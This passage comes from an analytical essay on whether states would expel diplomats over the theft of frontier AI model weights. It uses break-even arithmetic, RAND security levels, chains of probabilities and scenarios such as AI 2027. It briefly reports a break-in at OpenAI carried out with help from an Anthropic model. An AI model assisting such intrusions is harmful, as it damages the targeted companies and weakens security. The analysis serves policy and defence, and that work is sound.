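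Suppose a model's weights are worth $1 billion to a thief on the day of the theft and lose 90% of their value each year. They would be worth about $316 million after six months and $100 million after a year. A thief who needed nine months to assemble the chips to run the model would have lost more than four-fifths of the value before starting. The true decline may be slower, since the advantage of having a model may not fall as fast as the price of using it.

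Some uses of stolen technology do not depend on staying ahead for long. A state that stole an unusually capable AI model might use it to find weaknesses in other countries' software within weeks, and keep what it learned after the model was out of date. An unreleased model could also hold its value longer, because the market might offer nothing comparable.

### A break-even calculation

A simple example shows how the costs of expulsion compare with the value of the stolen technology. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

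| Assumed cost of the response | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing 60 officers at $1 million each | $60 million |
| Other work left undone, at $2 million per officer per year for three years | $360 million |
| Other losses, such as stranded sources and consular work | $100 million |
| Total | $520 million |

Suppose also that each attempt at theft has a 10 percent chance of leading to this response. The expected cost of an attempt is then 10 percent of $520 million, or $52 million. If an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the spying state gets the technology only half the time, so the technology must be worth more than $104 million for the theft to pay. In general:

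*break-even value = chance of the response × cost of the response ÷ chance of success*

The 10 percent is the chance that any one attempt leads to a mass expulsion, counting attempts that nobody discovers. It could come from a 40 percent chance that the host detects the theft and identifies the culprit, and a 25 percent chance that it then orders a mass expulsion. Taylor's 15 percent is a different measure because it covers only operations that were exposed. The formula leaves out the cost of running the operation, which would raise the break-even value somewhat.

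Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| None | $104 million |
| Replacing an officer costs $2 million | $116 million |
| Posts stay empty for one year | $56 million |
| Posts stay empty for ten years | $272 million |
| The host would have expelled 40 of the 60 anyway | $48 million |
| Only ten officers are left to expel | $34 million |
| The chance of the response is 2 percent | $21 million |
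| The chance of the response is 50 percent | $520 million |
| The chance of success is 10 percent | $520 million |
| The chance of success is 90 percent | $58 million |

The chances of a response and of success matter most, because they scale the whole result and have wide plausible ranges. Among the costs, how long posts stay empty matters much more than the cost of training new officers. A host that wants a credible threat should therefore focus less on how many people it expels than on whether it will act at all and whether it will refuse replacements.

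Better security raises the break-even value, just as a more credible threat does. Halving the chance that a theft succeeds, from 50 to 25 percent, raises it to $208 million, as would doubling the chance of the response. A company can improve its security without waiting for its government to risk a diplomatic quarrel.

On these assumptions, the F-18 radar documents would have been worth stealing for the research savings alone, which were about $200 million in today's money. Model weights worth $400 million to the thief would be worth stealing unless the chance of expulsion was above about 38 percent, and weights worth $5 billion would be worth stealing even if expulsion were certain. But if the $400 million weights lost nine-tenths of their value before the thief could use them, the remaining $40 million would not justify a 10 percent risk of expulsion.

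Some of what matters can't sensibly be valued in money. When a source goes to prison, the state that ran them loses more than a supply of documents. A consulate can give a state contacts that it could not buy later, as the American consulate in Chengdu did. A technology that might decide a war could be worth the expulsion of almost any number of diplomats to the state that wants it. Public humiliation may matter a great deal to some leaders and not at all to others.

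This comparison also assumes that the spying state acts as a single decision-maker, which it seldom does. In the Soviet system, the weapons industries got the technology and the KGB got the credit, while the foreign ministry had to manage with fewer diplomats. An intelligence chief who does not have to deal with empty embassy posts may approve a theft that does his country more harm than good.

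## Whether stealing frontier AI weights would lead to expulsions

No precedent directly shows how likely a state is to have its diplomats expelled for stealing the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. As of 5 December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen such weights, and no official seems to have publicly threatened to expel diplomats over such a theft. The best-known loss of weights was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model for anyone to download. Meta had shared the model only with approved researchers.

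The theft of frontier AI weights is a realistic possibility. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make only a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and most insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
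| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Anthropic objected that the assessors had no access to its internal systems. But in August the company had said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attacks, and that no frontier developer was secure against them. In September, researchers from a small Indian security firm broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

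### Six conditions for a public expulsion

A government can expel diplomats over a theft only if someone notices it. A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy, and its customers see no difference. The files are very large, so an alert company may spot the transfer. The theft could also come to light later if a rival released a model that behaved much like the original, but an intelligence service that used the stolen model only for its own work would not leave that clue. Western governments had little evidence of the KGB's organised collection of technology until Vladimir Vetrov provided it, 11 years after the programme began.

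The company also has to tell its government. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Next, the government has to identify the state responsible. American officials tentatively blamed Russia for SolarWinds within a month of its discovery, and companies can sometimes identify the state themselves. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it believed was run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. A government needs less evidence to expel a diplomat than to convict a thief,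 because the Vienna Convention does not require it to give reasons for an expulsion, but it still has to be confident enough to risk a diplomatic dispute.

The government must also regard a company's loss as an injury to the country, which it probably would for frontier weights. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that the United States must not let its progress in AI help China's national security apparatus. It made that argument about distillation, which gives the copier less than the weights would.

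However, the United States would find it awkward to call the theft a breach of the rules. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry protested after a CIA official reportedly called Chinese companies legitimate targets for espionage, according to *China slams US espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The American distinction between spying for national security and stealing to help domestic firms is also harder to apply to a frontier model, because the same weights can serve a company's customers and a military's hackers.

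Even a government that is sure of its case may not want to make it publicly. An accusation can expose the source that identified the thief, embarrass the company and reveal that its defences failed. The accused state will also deny the charge, as China did in April 2026 when it called the distillation claims groundless, according to SecurityWeek, and the accuser then has to decide how much evidence to publish. But three American agencies named six Chinese companies in September, just before Xi Jinping's visit. If Washington wanted to avoid publicity, it could still privately ask an official to leave, as it sometimes did during the Cold War.

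The government then has to accept retaliation from China, which is almost certain. China closed the American consulate in Chengdu three days after the Houston order, and in July 2026 it threatened countermeasures just because the United States had shortened journalists' visas (Rowe, 2026, *China threatens 'countermeasures' after DHS cuts journalists' visa duration*).

Losing a minor consulate might not trouble Washington much. In the summer of 2026 the State Department told Congress it planned to close five posts, none of them in China, to cut costs, according to *US reportedly plans to close five foreign missions* (Shen, 2026). But the posts in China are harder to do without, because Americans can learn less about the country from outside. Damage to the trade truce would probably worry the White House more than the loss of any one consulate.

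Finally, the government has to choose expulsion, alone or with other measures. Expulsion would probably be one of several measures, as it was after SolarWinds, because expelling officials would not limit how the thief used the weights.

### How the chain shrinks the total

The table gives illustrative probabilities for a case in which a Chinese state agency hacks an American company and copies its best model. Each probability assumes all the conditions above it hold. The figures are guesses, and they matter less than how they combine.

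| Condition | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices the theft and tells the government | 70% | 70% |
| The government identifies China as the culprit | 70% | 49% |
| It treats the loss as a national injury | 85% | 42% |
| It is willing to say so publicly | 60% | 25% |
| It accepts the likely retaliation | 60% | 15% |
| It chooses expulsion or a consulate closure | 40% | 6% |

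Five of the six conditions are more likely than not, but the chance that all six hold is 6 percent. Raising every probability by ten percentage points brings the combined chance to 15 percent, and lowering every one by ten brings it to 2 percent.

The last four conditions together imply a 12 percent chance of expulsion once the government knows who did it. Of the six large state intrusions since 2014 that this history covers (the five in the earlier table and the Microsoft Exchange breach), only SolarWinds led the United States to expel anyone. That is 17 percent, but Russia was behind SolarWinds, and none of the four Chinese commercial or personal-data cases led to an expulsion. This is only a rough check, because six cases are few and the guesses in the table already reflect them.

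Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions are met. People tend to estimate each condition on its own, which can make the result badly wrong because the conditions are not independent. An angry government is more willing to accuse China, accept retaliation and expel people.

Suppose that half of all such thefts happen while relations are calm and half during a crisis. In calm periods, the last three probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 percent. In a crisis, they are 80, 80 and 60 percent. The averages still match the table, but the chance of expulsion is now about 1 percent in calm periods and 16 percent in a crisis, which averages almost 9 percent instead of 6. The overall figure also doesn't show how much the timing of the theft matters, which is what a planner in Beijing would most want to know.

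Some conditions for expulsion can conflict. For example, if the best evidence against China comes from a spy inside its intelligence service, American officials may be certain of the culprit and still refuse to say anything that could expose their source.

If the other assumptions in the earlier break-even example hold, a 6 percent chance of mass expulsion would deter only thefts worth less than about $62 million to the thief. A 16 percent chance would raise that figure to about $166 million. Frontier weights could easily be worth more than that to a company that could use them quickly.

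### Four ways the weights could be stolen

The path from theft to expulsion looks very different if someone other than a state hacker takes the weights. The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely the victim's government is to publicly expel diplomats or close a consulate once it knows who took them.

| Scenario | Closest precedent | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A consular officer recruits a laboratory employee | The Dutch network of 2020 | 70% |
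| A state agency hacks in from abroad | American responses to Chinese hacking since 2014 | 12% |
| A private firm steals and its government benefits | The distillation accusations of 2026 | 3% |
| An ally steals | Franco-American disputes in the 1990s | 10% |

A consular officer who recruited an employee would almost certainly have to leave, like the Russian officer who ran the Dutch network. The United States might prefer to remove him quietly, as it did with two Chinese embassy officials in 2019. But it would also want to prosecute the employee, and a trial would make the case hard to keep secret. The United States could in principle prosecute the officer too, unless an agreement between the two countries gives consuls more protection than the 1963 Vienna Convention does.

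Washington would be much less likely to close the officer's consulate. If he worked in San Francisco, the closest Chinese consulate to many of the leading AI companies, closing it could prompt China to close a valuable American consulate, such as the one in Shanghai. The Houston closure suggests Washington might take that risk if officials had been complaining about the consulate for years and the theft gave them an occasion to act.

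A hack from abroad would more likely lead to criminal charges, sanctions or tighter controls on chips. If Russia's SVR stole the weights, the United States would be more likely to expel diplomats, as it did after the SolarWinds hack. But Russia would have more trouble using the weights, because it has fewer advanced chips and no leading AI company.

Expulsion is least likely if a private firm steals the weights, even if its government ends up using them. The United States has not publicly expelled anyone over distillation, although it thinks Beijing probably knew about the copying. Stealing weights would be a clearer crime than distillation, so prosecutors would have a stronger case against the firm and its employees. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking secrets about Google's AI hardware and software while he was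 involved with technology companies in China. No expulsion is known to have followed.

Expulsions would be more likely if investigators found that an official had ordered the theft or helped with it. A government that knowingly accepts stolen weights has also done more than fail to stop its companies from copying, and the victim's government might expel a science attaché to make that point. But the victim's government would have to explain why it was punishing the attaché for something a company did.

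An ally caught stealing weights would probably get a private complaint and a request to withdraw the people involved. France and the United States both tried to handle spying by allies quietly in the 1990s. The victim could also share less intelligence with the ally or restrict its access to new models, which might hurt more than losing a few embassy staff. The theft could damage the relationship too, since Taylor found that exposed spying did serious damage more often between allies than between adversaries.

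### Why the reaction could be stronger than before

All these precedents concern technologies that did one job, such as a radar or a jet engine, whereas a frontier model has many uses, some of them military. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt the world's data. Faisal points out that an adversary who obtained the same discoveries, by theft or its own research, could in theory read huge amounts of sensitive Western information. If stolen weights let another state make such discoveries, American officials would see the theft as a direct threat to their own secrets and care much less about the research money it saved the thief.

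Public alarm could also force a government to act. The Chinese balloon of 2023, which people could see from the ground, brought a stronger American response than the invisible theft of personnel records in 2015. The public wouldn't see a theft of AI weights either, but many people already fear powerful AI, and a headline about China taking America's best model would be easy to understand. But Washington did not publicly expel any Chinese diplomats even over the balloon.

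Congress would add pressure. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In June the House committee on China held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage, where its chairman, John Moolenaar, accused Beijing of an "epic campaign" against the United States, according to Beijing Bulletin's *Alarm bell for us*. A House committee report called the copying of models "state-adjacent, and strategically directed" and found that American deterrence was not working, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

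A theft of weights would strengthen that view and make it harder for a president to do nothing. But members of Congress have mostly asked for sanctions and better defences. If they got their way after a theft, the response might be harsh without including the expulsion of diplomats.

### What a government might do instead

The easiest alternative to expulsion would be to keep the theft secret. The company would want to reassure its customers and investors, and the government may want time to learn what the thief is doing with the weights. If American intelligence could watch the stolen model in use, for example, it might learn much about Chinese hacking plans. China would learn from an expulsion that the United States knew about the theft. But secrecy would become harder as more people found out, and a president who had hidden the theft would face an angry Congress if it leaked.

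Negotiations would also weigh against expulsion. An American president who valued the new AI dialogue with China might raise the theft there in private and ask for something in return, such as a promise not to give the weights to China's military. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but the two governments made a similar bargain in their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking.

American officials also have penalties that seem to fit the offence better than expulsions. Criminal charges name the people responsible, and sanctions can take business away from a company. Chip controls may do the most to limit the value of stolen weights, because a thief needs chips to run them on a large scale. In an essay about the state of AI competition in 2028, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on computing power and action against distillation, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24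 months. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but that also gives it reason to consider which penalties would hurt them.

In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold those who copy AI models accountable. The last phrase could cover expulsions, but no official has publicly said that it does. Two Lawfare commentators wrote that they were "sadly, underwhelmed" by the list, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls the memo a meaningful first step that left important problems unaddressed.

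Expulsions could accompany any of these measures. Sanctions and chip rules can take months to prepare, so a president who wanted a quick and visible response could announce ten expulsions on the day the charges became public. The expulsions would then serve mainly as a signal.

### What published scenarios assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known fictional account of a weight theft. It is based on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and is meant to predict events rather than recommend a policy. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, after the fictional American company OpenBrain has decided not to release the model. OpenBrain notices the theft immediately and tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable".

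The president responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and ordering cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a well-protected site. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, but neither expels diplomats or closes a consulate.

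In the scenario, therefore, the victim detects the theft and identifies the thief. In reality, detection and attribution might be the hardest part. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Chinese spies to take research ideas from American companies for years, because ideas are easier to steal than weights and their theft is much harder to detect. In a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, but without much subtlety.

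In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider how states might stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. They expect governments to threaten sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and put the theft of weights low on their escalation ladder. They think it implausible that a company could protect its weights against a superpower, and expect some kinds of sabotage to bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the paper, repeats the argument that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an overwhelming advantage.

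These works don't mention expulsions, but that is weak evidence that governments would not use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about preventing one state from dominating the others, and *AI 2027* covers the theft and its aftermath in a few paragraphs, so an exchange of ten diplomats might have seemed too minor to include. A president willing to sabotage a Chinese data centre would probably also be willing to expel some consular officers. The works are better evidence that expulsions would be a low priority. If American leaders believed that stolen weights could decide the competition with China, they would focus mostly on stopping China from using them, and expulsions would contribute very little to that.
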